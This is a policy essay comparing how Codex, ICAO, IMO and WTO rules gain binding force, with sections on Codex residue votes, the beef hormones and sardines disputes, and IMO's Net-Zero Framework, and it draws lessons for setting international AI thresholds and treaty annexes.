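The Codex committee on veterinary drugs sent the ractopamine limits to the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 2007, and the Commission's members argued about them for five years. Attempts to find a compromise made some members more suspicious. In the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2011) session report, the EU complained of irregularities in the talks and said the organisers had not always been transparent or neutral.

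In July 2012 the Commission gave up on consensus and voted. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members chose a secret ballot by 92 votes to 41, agreed to proceed by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. Seven members abstained from the final vote, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

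The opponents included the EU, China, India and Russia, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012). The United States supported the limits but said voting should remain a rare exception. HealthforAnimals, the drug companies' federation, called the outcome a landmark in *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012).

Codex had much the same argument over zilpaterol, a growth drug for cattle. In November 2022 the Commission voted to adopt the residue limits at Step 5 but voted against changing its rules to let it go straight to Step 8 (Food Law News, 2022). It adopted the limits by another vote on 28 November 2023 (FAO, 2023). Shortly before that vote, Britain proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat produced with zilpaterol only by mutual agreement, and China supported it. Leprêtre (2024) writes that the chairman passed on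 advice from FAO's and WHO's lawyers, who generally opposed footnotes about how members had come to adopt a standard. The footnote would not have changed any residue limit, but its supporters wanted a way to refuse the meat, which is hard to do under trade law once a Codex limit exists.

### Whether AI has anything like a residue limit

A residue limit works because chemists in Rome and Beijing can test the same piece of liver and get nearly the same number. Codex therefore lowers a limit for veterinary drug residues only as far as practical laboratory methods allow. Aviation has similar quantities, such as stall speed, the speed below which an aircraft's wings no longer produce enough lift. A test pilot can find it by slowing down until the aircraft stalls, and another pilot can repeat the test.

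Regulating AI by the computation used in training is more like weighing a pig's feed than testing its liver, because it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. A score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as the share of realistic hacking tasks a model completes, would be closer to the liver test.

To turn such a score into a limit, experts would need a counterpart to the 67 micrograms, meaning a score at which they could expect no serious harm. Nobody has established one. Harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. A safety factor would also be hard to choose. JECFA's factor of 50 allowed for people more sensitive than the six healthy men tested, and scientists have long experience of how much people vary. A model's score can rise after the test if users give it better tools or more time, and experts have no comparable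 experience of how much to allow for that.

Tests of AI models are also less dependable than chemical assays. Test questions leak into training data, and scoring programs sometimes reject correct answers. Both faults have appeared in leading benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, add that the same model may behave differently on prompts that nobody tried during certification. A certificate would then describe little beyond the model's behaviour in the test.

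These are good reasons to think that binding limits on AI would be premature. The ractopamine case weakens the argument a little, because it shows that an international limit can rest on thin evidence. JECFA used the data it had instead of waiting for a large trial, and left a wide safety margin. Poor data alone therefore don't rule out a limit for AI. The greater difficulty is that AI evaluators have no agreed scale for measuring such a margin.

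### Starting with rules on process

The usual reply is to begin with process standards, which set out how a company should manage risk, test its models and respond to incidents, but don't set a score that a model must reach. AI standards work has followed this approach. The main international forum is a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in which national delegations have equal votes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that the subcommittee first produced mostly terminology and general guidance, then shifted towards risk management. Standards for measuring and testing models lagged behind.

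The subcommittee would struggle to keep a numerical limit up to date because it works slowly, waits for its members to propose topics, and typically revises a standard every five years. It also sells most of its standards, whereas anyone can read a Codex limit for free.

Europe has had trouble even with less ambitious standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume it meets the matching part of the law. The two bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the legal duties the standards were supposed to support, which concern high-risk uses of AI such as sorting job applications. The finished standards won't establish which tests a frontier model must pass.

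Process standards also have a political advantage. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that standards of this kind, such as plans for responding to incidents, are the ones the United States and China could most plausibly agree on, and that safety thresholds are better suited to a smaller group of like-minded countries. That seems right, since a government can accept a duty to have a response plan without accepting another country's view of how capable a model should be allowed to be.

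Aviation and shipping also have process standards, but they added them late. Annex 19, on safety management, is the newest of ICAO's Annexes, and IMO made its code on the management of shipping companies mandatory only in 1998, decades after its rules on lifeboats. By then, inspectors could use plenty of physical requirements to check whether a company's procedures worked. An AI inspector would have few such requirements, so a developer could follow every procedure, keep excellent records and still release a dangerous model. Wasi and colleagues see the same weakness in copying ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard, because it governs how a company works and not what its product does.

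Wasi and colleagues propose that each AI system carry a label in a fixed, machine-readable format, with measurements of bias, energy use and the origin of its data. Governments could apply different legal thresholds to the same label. The proposed measurements don't cover loss of control or a system's ability to help with weapons, but the format could include measurements that do. They also warn that large companies may shape standards to suit themselves. This risk is serious when the developers hold most of the data, as Elanco did.

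JMPR's method for pesticides may be a better starting point for AI than JECFA's for drugs. An expert committee could measure how often a fixed set of attempts to extract help with a weapon succeeds against the most careful developers' models, and recommend that rate as the limit for all developers. It would have to keep the attempts secret and replace them often. A regulator could then identify a developer whose safeguards were worse than those its competitors already had, although meeting the limit would not prove that a model was safe.

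## How aviation and shipping standards bind states without new ratification

A treaty normally binds a state only to what that state has accepted, so a vote at ICAO in Montreal or IMO in London does not by itself change a country's obligations. Until the 1970s, each government had to accept each change to the shipping rules separately. ICAO and IMO avoid the need for separate acceptance by treating a government's silence as agreement, but they differ in what a government can do if it disagrees.

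### When silence meant no

States adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none took effect. Amendments to the early conventions usually needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which, as IMO points out, was normally more acceptances than the treaty had needed to come into force. The number required also rose as countries joined, so an amendment that needed 20 acceptances with 30 parties would need 60 with 90.

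Accepting an amendment took work by ministries and sometimes parliaments, and a government that took no action counted the same as one that refused. Governments probably didn't dislike the amendments themselves, since the 1974 treaty included all of them.

Amendments to ICAO's own treaty still depend on ratification, which can be slow. Enlarging its Council took a ten-year wait. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists several amendments still not in force, including one agreed in 1989 to add four members to the Air Navigation Commission.

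### How an ICAO Standard takes effect

Four articles of the Chicago Convention let ICAO's technical rules bind states without the delay of new ratification, and a fifth removes states' right to opt out over the high seas.

Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states promise to collaborate towards uniform rules, and ICAO must adopt standards to that end. The article lists subjects such as licensing, airworthiness and air traffic control, and also covers other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency as they arise. A state that ratifies the Convention therefore agrees to how these rules will be made before it has seen them.

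Under Article 54, the Council adopts standards, and Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote. The Council grew from 36 seats to 40 in 2026, so a Standard now needs 27 votes instead of 24, which is 14 per cent of ICAO's 193 members. ICAO then sends the text to every member. The Standard becomes effective after three months, or a longer period that the Council chooses, unless a majority of all members, currently 97, register their disapproval.

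Article 38 lets a state depart from a Standard without anyone's permission. A state that finds a Standard impracticable, or thinks it necessary to have a different rule, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its practice and the Standard. When ICAO amends a Standard, a state that isn't going to change its own rules has 60 days from adoption to say so or to indicate what it will do instead. ICAO passes this information to the other members.

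Governments disapprove of a Standard and opt out of it in separate steps. According to Thaker (2018), in *Implementation of Annex 9*, ICAO's letters to governments include one form for disapproval and another for reporting compliance or differences. In a letter about changes to Annex 9, which covers border formalities, ICAO (2020) reminded members that returning only the disapproval form does not opt them out. That form counts as a vote against the Standard, but if the Standard takes effect anyway, the government must still comply or report its differences on the other form.

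European countries had to use the second form after ICAO amended its rules for private flying in 2020. The amendment required a specific approval for electronic flight bags, the tablets and similar devices that replace paper charts in the cockpit. According to an EU document reproduced by EU Monitor, this conflicted with the EU's own regulation, so member states would have to notify a difference. Most differences are probably about this minor, and notifying them lets foreign pilots and regulators know where local practice differs from the ICAO standard.

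Article 12 allows no differences over the high seas, where "the rules in force shall be those established under this Convention". ICAO's Council has designated Annex 2, the rules of the air, as those rules. They cover such things as which of two converging aircraft gives way, and that rule would be useless if each airline over the Atlantic followed its own country's version. No state governs that airspace, so no state has a local rule to protect. The exception is narrow, because Article 12 covers flight and manoeuvre and leaves subjects such as airworthiness to the ordinary system.

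Even without an opt-out, Article 12 depends on each state to prosecute violations by its own aircraft. CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026) reports that ICAO called this enforcement "inconsistent" in October 2026. ICAO's Legal Committee proposed a guidance document, the first on the subject in about eighty years, and a system for officials to alert each other to suspected violations.

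### Is a Standard law if a state may depart from it?

The wording of Article 37 supports those who, like Albisinni, argue that the standards are not binding. Article 38 also lets each government judge for itself whether a different rule is "necessary". A standard looks rather like advice if a government can end its duty to follow it by filing a notice.

ICAO describes its Standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that a Standard binds a state except where the state has notified a difference. The EU takes much the same view. According to a document on the Austrian Parliament's website, states notify disapproval, differences or compliance before the measures become legally binding.

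ICAO's answer seems the better one, because a government that does nothing acquires a duty, which a guideline would not impose. Departing from a standard can also make international flights harder. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the failures, and it needs permission from each foreign state it enters. The critics are right that the firm part of the obligation is the duty to disclose departures.

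ICAO's audits found that more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences from ICAO standards, according to a passage from an ICAO manual carried by GlobalSpec, which sells technical standards. This figure doesn't measure how many differences go unreported, and that number is unknown. A state with a poor system might comply with nearly every standard and have few differences to report.

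Some of the failure is ICAO's fault. A paper for the ICAO Assembly acknowledged that ICAO's documents needed to be clearer and more consistent about what counts as a difference. Another asked the Council to find out why countries were struggling to meet the dates for certain ICAO Standards. A state that doesn't notify ICAO of a difference may already comply, may intend to comply later, or may never have compared its rules with the Standard. These cases are legally the same, but a pilot may not learn which one applies until approaching a runway.

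### Tacit acceptance at IMO

SOLAS 1974 changed the amendment rules for shipping so that a state's silence counts as accepting a technical amendment rather than rejecting it. Under Article VIII, the parties adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote in the expanded Maritime Safety Committee or at a special conference. It then counts as accepted on a set date, normally two years after IMO sends it out (the parties can shorten this to one year), unless objections come from more than one third of the parties or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. It enters into force six months after acceptance. According to IMO, amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months to enter into force.

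A party that objects in time is not bound, even if the amendment takes effect for other parties. A party can also take up to one more year to apply the change. But once the deadline has passed, SOLAS has no equivalent to ICAO's Article 38, which lets a state notify a difference years later. Tacit acceptance doesn't cover changes to the main articles or to the chapter on surveys and certificates, which still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

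| | ICAO Standard | SOLAS technical amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts it | 27 of the 40 Council states | Two-thirds of parties present and voting |
| What stops it for everyone | Disapproval by a majority of members | Objections by more than one third of parties, or by parties with half of world tonnage |
| How one state avoids it | By notifying a difference, even years later | By objecting before the deadline |
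| Effect of silence | The state must comply | The state must comply |

The pollution treaty MARPOL has nearly the same procedure. Its Annex VI, on air pollution, has 108 parties, according to IMO.

1. To adopt an amendment, two-thirds of those voting must say yes. If all 108 vote, that means 72. Abstentions don't count, so if 40 parties abstain, 46 votes are enough, which is well under half of the parties.
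2. Parties then have at least ten months to object. MARPOL requires objections from one third of the parties, which is 36. Under the SOLAS wording, "more than one third", a treaty of the same size would need 37.
3. Parties with half of the world's tonnage can also stop it. Recent UN figures for carrying capacity, a slightly different measure, put Liberia at roughly 17 per cent of the world fleet, Panama at 16 and the Marshall Islands at 13. Together they have about 46 per cent, which isn't enough. Singapore, with about 6 per cent, would take the total to 52, and four countries would have stopped the amendment.
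4. If neither group is large enough, the amendment enters into force six months later for every party that did not object.

The tonnage test protects the states that would have to apply a rule to the most ships. But it counts ships by flag, so a Greek-owned tanker registered in Liberia adds to Liberia's tonnage rather than Greece's. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, finds that no treaty effectively defines the link. International judges have also ruled that other countries may not disregard a ship's nationality on the ground that the link is missing. Much of the blocking power therefore belongs to countries that compete for foreign owners' registration fees.

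### How a code becomes binding

States make an IMO code mandatory by adding a short rule to SOLAS that requires ships to comply with the code. They can therefore use a code as advice for years and make it compulsory later without rewriting it.

The International Ship and Port Facility Security Code shows how quickly such standards can bind states. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists could use a ship as a weapon or smuggle a weapon in a container. In December 2002, a conference in London adopted the code and a new SOLAS chapter that made it mandatory. Both took effect on 1 July 2004, less than nineteen months later. Ships had to have a security plan and a trained security officer, and governments had to assess the security of each port facility that served ships on international voyages.

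Only Part A of the code is mandatory, and Part B is guidance on how to meet it. The new chapter requires states to amend Part A through the tacit acceptance procedure, while the Maritime Safety Committee can change Part B under its own rules. Without the requirement for Part A, a committee could rewrite a binding text without giving the parties a chance to object.

The code also extended SOLAS, which governments had ratified as a treaty on ship safety, to guards and fences on land. Governments could have argued that this needed a new treaty, but they didn't press the point, largely because the United States, whose market every shipping country needed, wanted the code quickly and was imposing similar rules at home. Tacit acceptance saved years of waiting for ratifications, but governments agreed to the code because of the politics of 2002.

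### The Net-Zero Framework

IMO's attempt to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions used almost the same procedure, this time with the United States opposed. The Net-Zero Framework would add a chapter to MARPOL Annex VI for ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tons. Each ship would have to keep its emissions per unit of fuel energy below a limit that falls every year. A ship over the limit could use credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund, which would reward clean ships and help poorer countries.

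IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025, with the United States absent. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, notes that many states abstained and calls the support "less than impressive". IMO was due to adopt the rules at a special session that October, and they would have taken effect in late 2027.

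The American campaign began in the summer. In the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, Rubio, Lutnick and two other cabinet members called the framework a global carbon tax and said the President would not accept an agreement that unfairly burdened the country. On 10 October, the week before the session, the government said it might punish countries that voted in favour by barring their ships from American ports, restricting visas and putting sanctions on officials, Shakil and Baertlein (2025) reported for Reuters.

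At the session, some states proposed that the framework should require explicit acceptance, as amendments did before the 1970s. BIMCO considers this proposal crucial to what happened. The draft contained fixed dates that began soon after the 16 months that tacit acceptance would take. Under explicit acceptance, nobody could have known when the rules would start, or whether they would, and some obligations might have applied to dates already past. According to BIMCO, tacit acceptance had been the norm for changes to MARPOL and SOLAS for fifty years.

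The states never voted on that proposal, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed on 17 October by 57 votes to 49, and the law firm King & Spalding counts another 29 states that abstained or were absent. Adjourning needed only a simple majority, whereas adoption needed two-thirds of the Annex VI parties voting. The 49 states that wanted to continue were far short of two-thirds of those that voted, so adoption would probably have failed that day too. According to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*, the adjournment also delayed an unrelated plan to limit air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, because it was in the same package as the proposal.

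American threats surely mattered, but the framework's opponents also had arguments about consent. BIMCO reports that several states thought a fund collecting large sums went beyond MARPOL's purpose, although IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could use the treaty in this way if they chose. King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping* describes another complaint, that the text left important future rules to IMO's Secretariat without giving the parties enough control. A government that agrees in advance to let experts update a fire-safety rule has not necessarily agreed to let them design a system of charges.

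### What happened in 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked IMO to stop considering the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The committee refused at its spring meeting, where nearly 100 delegations spoke, but it opened the approved text to new amendments. The framework was still largely intact in early September, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) on the shipping news site gCaptain.

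Nearly 1,400 people registered for the November talks, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), but five days of negotiation settled none of the main disputes. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations now argued that any compulsory payment fell outside MARPOL Annex VI. On 30 November IMO reassigned the day reserved for the adoption vote to further negotiation.

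The meeting ended on 4 December without a vote, but it approved an outline for a different text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker. The outline replaces the two sets of emission limits with a single set that would split later, but it does not specify when or at what levels. It also lets shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* says such a text would need approval in April 2027 and adoption that October.

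IMO has not formally abandoned the original framework. But Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said the April talks would deal with the new text. He defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that division now could make later work on guidelines, verification and certification harder. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that governments seeking consensus may settle for something less ambitious than what they agreed in 2025. Carbon Brief says that most parties, including the EU, China and Brazil, still backed the framework.

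The way the treaty counts objections also justifies Dominguez's caution, though he didn't mention it. cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* quotes a German environmental campaigner who followed the talks and counted Panama and Liberia among the opponents. He is partisan, and neither country would necessarily have lodged a formal objection. But together they have about a third of the world fleet. If the rules had narrowly passed, Panama and Liberia could have joined with the Marshall Islands and one or two other large registries to block them during the ten-month objection period. The United States has too little merchant tonnage to have done this alone, but it could put pressure on countries with large fleets.

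Tacit acceptance could not help the framework, because a state's silence counts as acceptance only after states have adopted a text. Adoption requires governments to vote for the text in public, and other governments can punish them for doing so.

### The EU's adjustable threshold for AI

The European Union already has a procedure of this kind for one number in its AI Act, the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it outdated. The Commission does so by a delegated act, which it adopts itself under a power the AI Act gives it.

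Before adopting the act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of population. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law in all 27 countries. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either opposes the renewal.

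This is close to tacit acceptance, except that an EU government that dislikes the new threshold has to apply it, whereas a state that loses at IMO can exempt itself by objecting. Governments accept this because they have ratified treaties that give the EU an elected parliament and a court that can annul the Commission's act. EU law also confines delegated acts to "non-essential elements" of a statute, so the Commission can change which models the presumption covers but can't use this power to create a new duty for their developers.

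### A treaty with technical annexes

An international AI treaty could separate lasting duties from technical detail in the same way. Parliaments would ratify the main articles once. Those articles might require each state to have a regulator with the power to stop a release, ensure that models above a threshold are tested, and tell other governments about serious incidents. The threshold, list of tests and reporting deadlines would go into annexes, which member governments could amend without new ratification. A testing manual could begin as guidance and become binding later, as IMO's codes do.

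IMO's timetable would be too slow for a compute threshold. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a threshold that was right when adopted would be about two and a half times too high after MARPOL's minimum of 16 months. ICAO's three-month disapproval period would fit better, provided drafting took less than ICAO's usual two years.

The objection rule would be hard to copy. The obvious substitute for tonnage is a country's share of the world's AI computing capacity. No flag state has half of the world's ships, but the United States probably hosts more than half of the computing capacity for advanced AI. If countries with half of that capacity could block an amendment by objecting, the United States would have a veto that no country has in shipping. A rule counting only states would let a group with almost no AI industry bind the two countries that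 have most of it, and those two would be unlikely to join. The drafters could require objections from, say, three states with half of the capacity between them. The United States could then no longer block an amendment alone, but it might lose interest in joining.

In aviation, states publish their differences from the agreed standards, so foreign airlines and regulators can adjust. With AI, an opt-out might attract developers. If a state gave notice that it would not test models below ten times the agreed threshold, developers might move their training there and offer the resulting models everywhere. Publishing the opt-out would help other governments only if they could restrict those models at home. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention rules out opt-outs over the high seas, but it isn't a useful precedent because data centres are always in some country's territory. Governments would have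 to give up the right to opt out within their own borders, which is a much bigger concession.

Such a treaty requires governments to agree to rules they haven't yet read, and parliaments may not let them. After the shipping talks of October 2025, an American legislator announced a bill in the Washington Examiner piece *Come and tax it* that would require Senate approval for any tax or penalty a UN body imposed on American citizens or companies. A similar law for AI could require the United States, the country that matters most, to ratify rules it would otherwise accept tacitly.

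Governments have given this kind of consent when the subject was narrow and the later rules stayed recognisably within it, or when, as with port security, the powerful states wanted to go further. Moving a compute threshold, though it looks like a technical change, can bring a whole class of companies under regulation or release them from it. The treaty's main articles could therefore limit what an annex may do. They might let members move the threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 operations by tacit acceptance, and require ratification for anything beyond that range or for any charge or ban. A narrower range would make the treaty easier to ratify, but members would sooner have to collect acceptances one by one, as governments did under SOLAS 1960.

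## How trade law gives food standards their force

Codex food standards are voluntary, so they don't need tacit acceptance. But if a government's rule is stricter than the Codex standard and keeps out another country's food, that country can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the Codex standard has legal weight.

### What changed in 1995

The WTO began work in January 1995, and two of its agreements changed the effect of Codex standards. The agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (SPS) covers rules against risks such as drug residues in food and pests in crops. The agreement on technical barriers to trade (TBT) covers most other technical rules for products, including labels. Both agreements bind every WTO member.

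The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* lets governments protect health, but only to the extent necessary and with sufficient scientific evidence. Article 3 deals with international standards and names Codex among the bodies that write them. If Codex allows, for example, 10 micrograms of a drug per kilogram of beef, an importing country has three options.

| What the importing country does | Provision | Legal position |
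|---|---|---|
| Adopts the Codex limit in full | Article 3.2 | WTO judges presume that the rule is lawful, though a complainant can try to prove otherwise |
| Builds its rule on the Codex text but adopts only part of it | Article 3.1 | No presumption either way, and the complainant has to make its case |
| Sets a stricter limit or bans the drug | Article 3.3 | Lawful if the country has a risk assessment and meets the rest of the agreement |

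Article 5 sets the conditions for a stricter rule. Article 5.1 requires the government to base the rule on a risk assessment, and 5.2 requires it to consider the available scientific evidence. Article 5.5 forbids arbitrary differences in how much risk the government tolerates from case to case, if they amount to discrimination or disguised protectionism. The rule breaches 5.6 if a reasonably available alternative would protect people equally well and restrict trade significantly less. Article 5.7 allows a provisional rule when the evidence is insufficient, but the government must look for better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.

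Under Article 5, a government decides for itself how much risk to accept. It can choose to accept almost none, provided it can show that there is a risk.

In practice these rules work mostly against strict limits, because those are the ones exporters have reason to complain about. No foreign pig farmer loses a sale, for example, because the American limit for ractopamine is looser than the Codex one. Trade law therefore makes a Codex standard something like a ceiling on how strict import restrictions can be, and does little to make a lax country protect its own consumers.

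### The end of formal acceptance

The Codex Alimentarius Commission once asked governments to accept its standards one by one. Members were supposed to notify the Secretariat that they accepted a standard, or that they would at least let food that met it circulate freely, but few did. At a Codex committee meeting in 1999, several delegations said the procedure was redundant or had no legal meaning. Others valued the information it provided about national rules, and some wanted to wait until the status of Codex texts under the WTO agreements was clearer.

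In April 2005 the committee agreed to abolish the procedure. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Twenty-Second Session of the Codex Committee on General Principles* (2005) gives the majority's reasons: members had not used it for a long time, and it was no longer relevant under the WTO agreements. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, and some delegations wanted a simpler version, partly because not every Codex member belonged to the WTO. The full Commission abolished the procedure later that year. Suppan, of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, wrote about consumer groups and officials who thought Codex standards should be more than possible evidence in trade disputes.

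Codex thereby gave up its closest equivalent to ICAO's system of notified differences. A standard's legal effect no longer depended on whether a particular government had accepted it.

### Beef hormones

The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then called in trade matters, banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones in the 1980s. In 1995 Codex adopted standards for five of these hormones by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. It set residue limits for two synthetic hormones and decided that three natural ones needed no limits. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones, challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996.

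A WTO panel, which hears a case first, ruled against the EC in 1997. Article 3.1 requires governments to "base" their measures on international standards, and the panel read this as a duty to conform to them. A rule giving a different level of protection from the standard would therefore break Article 3.1 unless the government could justify it under Article 3.3. Under this reading, a standard that Codex had adopted by a margin of four votes would have come close to being law for every WTO member.

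In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected the panel's reading of "based on" as "conform to". It noted that a government can base a rule on a standard and still adopt only some of it, and that the drafters had used the two phrases in neighbouring paragraphs, presumably on purpose. The panel's reading would "transform those standards, guidelines and recommendations into binding norms", and the Appellate Body would not assume that states had agreed to this without much clearer wording. It treated a country's choice of a higher level of protection as a right rather than an exception that the country had to justify from the start.

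The EC lost anyway, because it had no adequate risk assessment. It argued that Article 3.3 allowed a stricter rule with either a "scientific justification" or an assessment under Article 5, and that it had the first. The Appellate Body conceded that the article was "not a model of clarity" but held that a stricter rule needs a risk assessment either way. The EC had studies linking the hormones to cancer in general, but it had not properly assessed the residues in meat from cattle treated to promote growth.

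The risk did not have to be large. One expert had estimated it at between zero and one in a million, and the panel dismissed this as not a scientifically identified risk. The Appellate Body objected to the panel's use of "probability", because the agreement refers to the "potential" for harm and sets no minimum level of risk. But a government can't rely only on the fact that science never proves anything completely safe.

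Raghavan (1998) reported from Geneva that both sides claimed success. The EC had 15 months to comply but kept the ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European exports a year, and Canada against a smaller amount. The United States put 100 per cent duties on goods such as Roquefort cheese. The EC commissioned more studies and rewrote the ban in 2003, largely as a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The Appellate Body considered the continuing retaliation in the WTO's *United States* (2008) but could not determine whether the new ban complied. Under a 2009 settlement, Europe kept the ban but opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States phased out its tariffs.

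The Codex standards contributed less to this result than people often suppose. Codex had no standard for a sixth hormone, and the EC lost on that one too, because Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment whether or not a standard exists. A government that copies a Codex standard doesn't need its own risk assessment and will probably win any dispute, while one that departs from the standard has to produce an assessment, and its opponent may cite the one by Codex's experts. The EC could afford the studies and the tariffs, but a small country that depends on a few export crops might well have dropped the ban.

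### Sardines

Peru had more success with a Codex standard on naming canned fish. A 1989 EC regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly in European waters. Peru cans a related fish, *Sardinops sagax*. The 1978 Codex standard for canned sardines lets sellers market *Sardinops* and 19 other species as sardines if they add a qualifier such as a country or species name, as in "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained in March 2001, according to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative.

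This case fell under the TBT agreement because a fish's name isn't a health matter. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" their technical regulations, except where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective.

The EC argued that its regulation dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus* and matched the part of the Codex standard on that species. The WTO's Appellate Body compared this to arguing that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16. In September 2002 it ruled that a regulation can't be based on a standard it contradicts, and that the EC's regulation contradicted the Codex standard by banning a name the standard allowed.

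The EC also argued that the rule protected consumers because they took "sardines" to mean the European fish. This would have been a good defence, but the panel found that the evidence did not establish it for most member states. The Appellate Body put the burden on Peru to show that the Codex standard was effective and appropriate, and found that Peru had done so. In 2003 the EC changed its regulation to allow the word "sardines" with the species' scientific name.

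The governments that wrote the standard in 1978 could not have known that it would decide a trade dispute in 2002, because they adopted it as voluntary advice and only a later treaty gave it legal effect. The Appellate Body also held that a standard can count under the TBT agreement even if the standard-setting body adopted it without consensus.

Europe gave way on sardines but held out on hormones partly because the law differed. The SPS agreement, which governed the hormones dispute, expressly protects a country's right to choose its own level of safety. In the sardines dispute, the EC had no good evidence for its rule on fish names. Politics also mattered, because many European voters cared about hormones in beef but few cared what Peru called its fish.

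### Contested votes and unheard appeals

Once a Codex standard could help win a trade dispute, governments had more reason to fight over its adoption. The hormones vote in 1995, the WTO's first year, was close, and the ractopamine vote in 2012 was even closer. Hormones were already divisive before the WTO existed, since Codex had rejected limits for them in 1991, but trade law probably made these disputes harder to settle. A government that might once have ignored an unwelcome standard may now have to defend its import ban at the WTO.

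Each side tends to see only the other as playing politics. NASDA, the association of American state agriculture departments, complains in its *Letter supporting the mission of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* that some participants use Codex to advance national or regional trade agendas. The same letter supports American engagement partly because it helps American farm trade.

Enforcement has weakened more clearly. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019 and has been unable to hear new appeals since. WTO members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal to a body with no judges, and the complainant never gets authority to retaliate. The EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not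 joined them. If the hormones case began today, the EC could stall an American complaint indefinitely after losing before the panel.

Codex standards still matter without the Appellate Body. Governments can question each other's rules in the WTO's SPS committee, and Article 5.8 entitles an exporting country to an explanation for a rule that doesn't follow an international standard. Countries with few toxicologists also have good reason to copy Codex limits, whatever happens at the WTO.

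The American withdrawal from WHO, one of Codex's two parent agencies, has so far affected Codex less than one might expect. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025. Fortin's *What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means for its participation* explains that the United States had agreed to give a year's notice, but the order stopped all funding and contact at once. The country keeps its seat in Codex because it also belongs to FAO. It arranged to host the committee on veterinary drugs in Minneapolis in March 2026, according to the U.S. Codex Office's *Meeting of the Codex Committee on Residues of Veterinary Drugs in Foods*, and a later notice from the same office invited comments ahead of the milk committee's meeting. The scientific work is more at risk, because WHO helps run and fund the expert committees on additives and pesticides and has lost its largest funder.

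### ISO/IEC standards on AI

ISO and IEC standards on AI could gain force through the TBT agreement much as the sardine standard did. The SPS agreement names Codex, but the TBT agreement leaves open which bodies count. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels, sets out the Appellate Body's test. The standard must come from a recognised body open to all WTO members, and the Appellate Body also considers whether that organisation works openly, impartially and by consensus. Mexico's preferred standard failed because countries could not freely join the organisation behind it. ISO and the IEC would very likely pass, since they admit national bodies worldwide and the TBT agreement takes much of its vocabulary from one of their guides.

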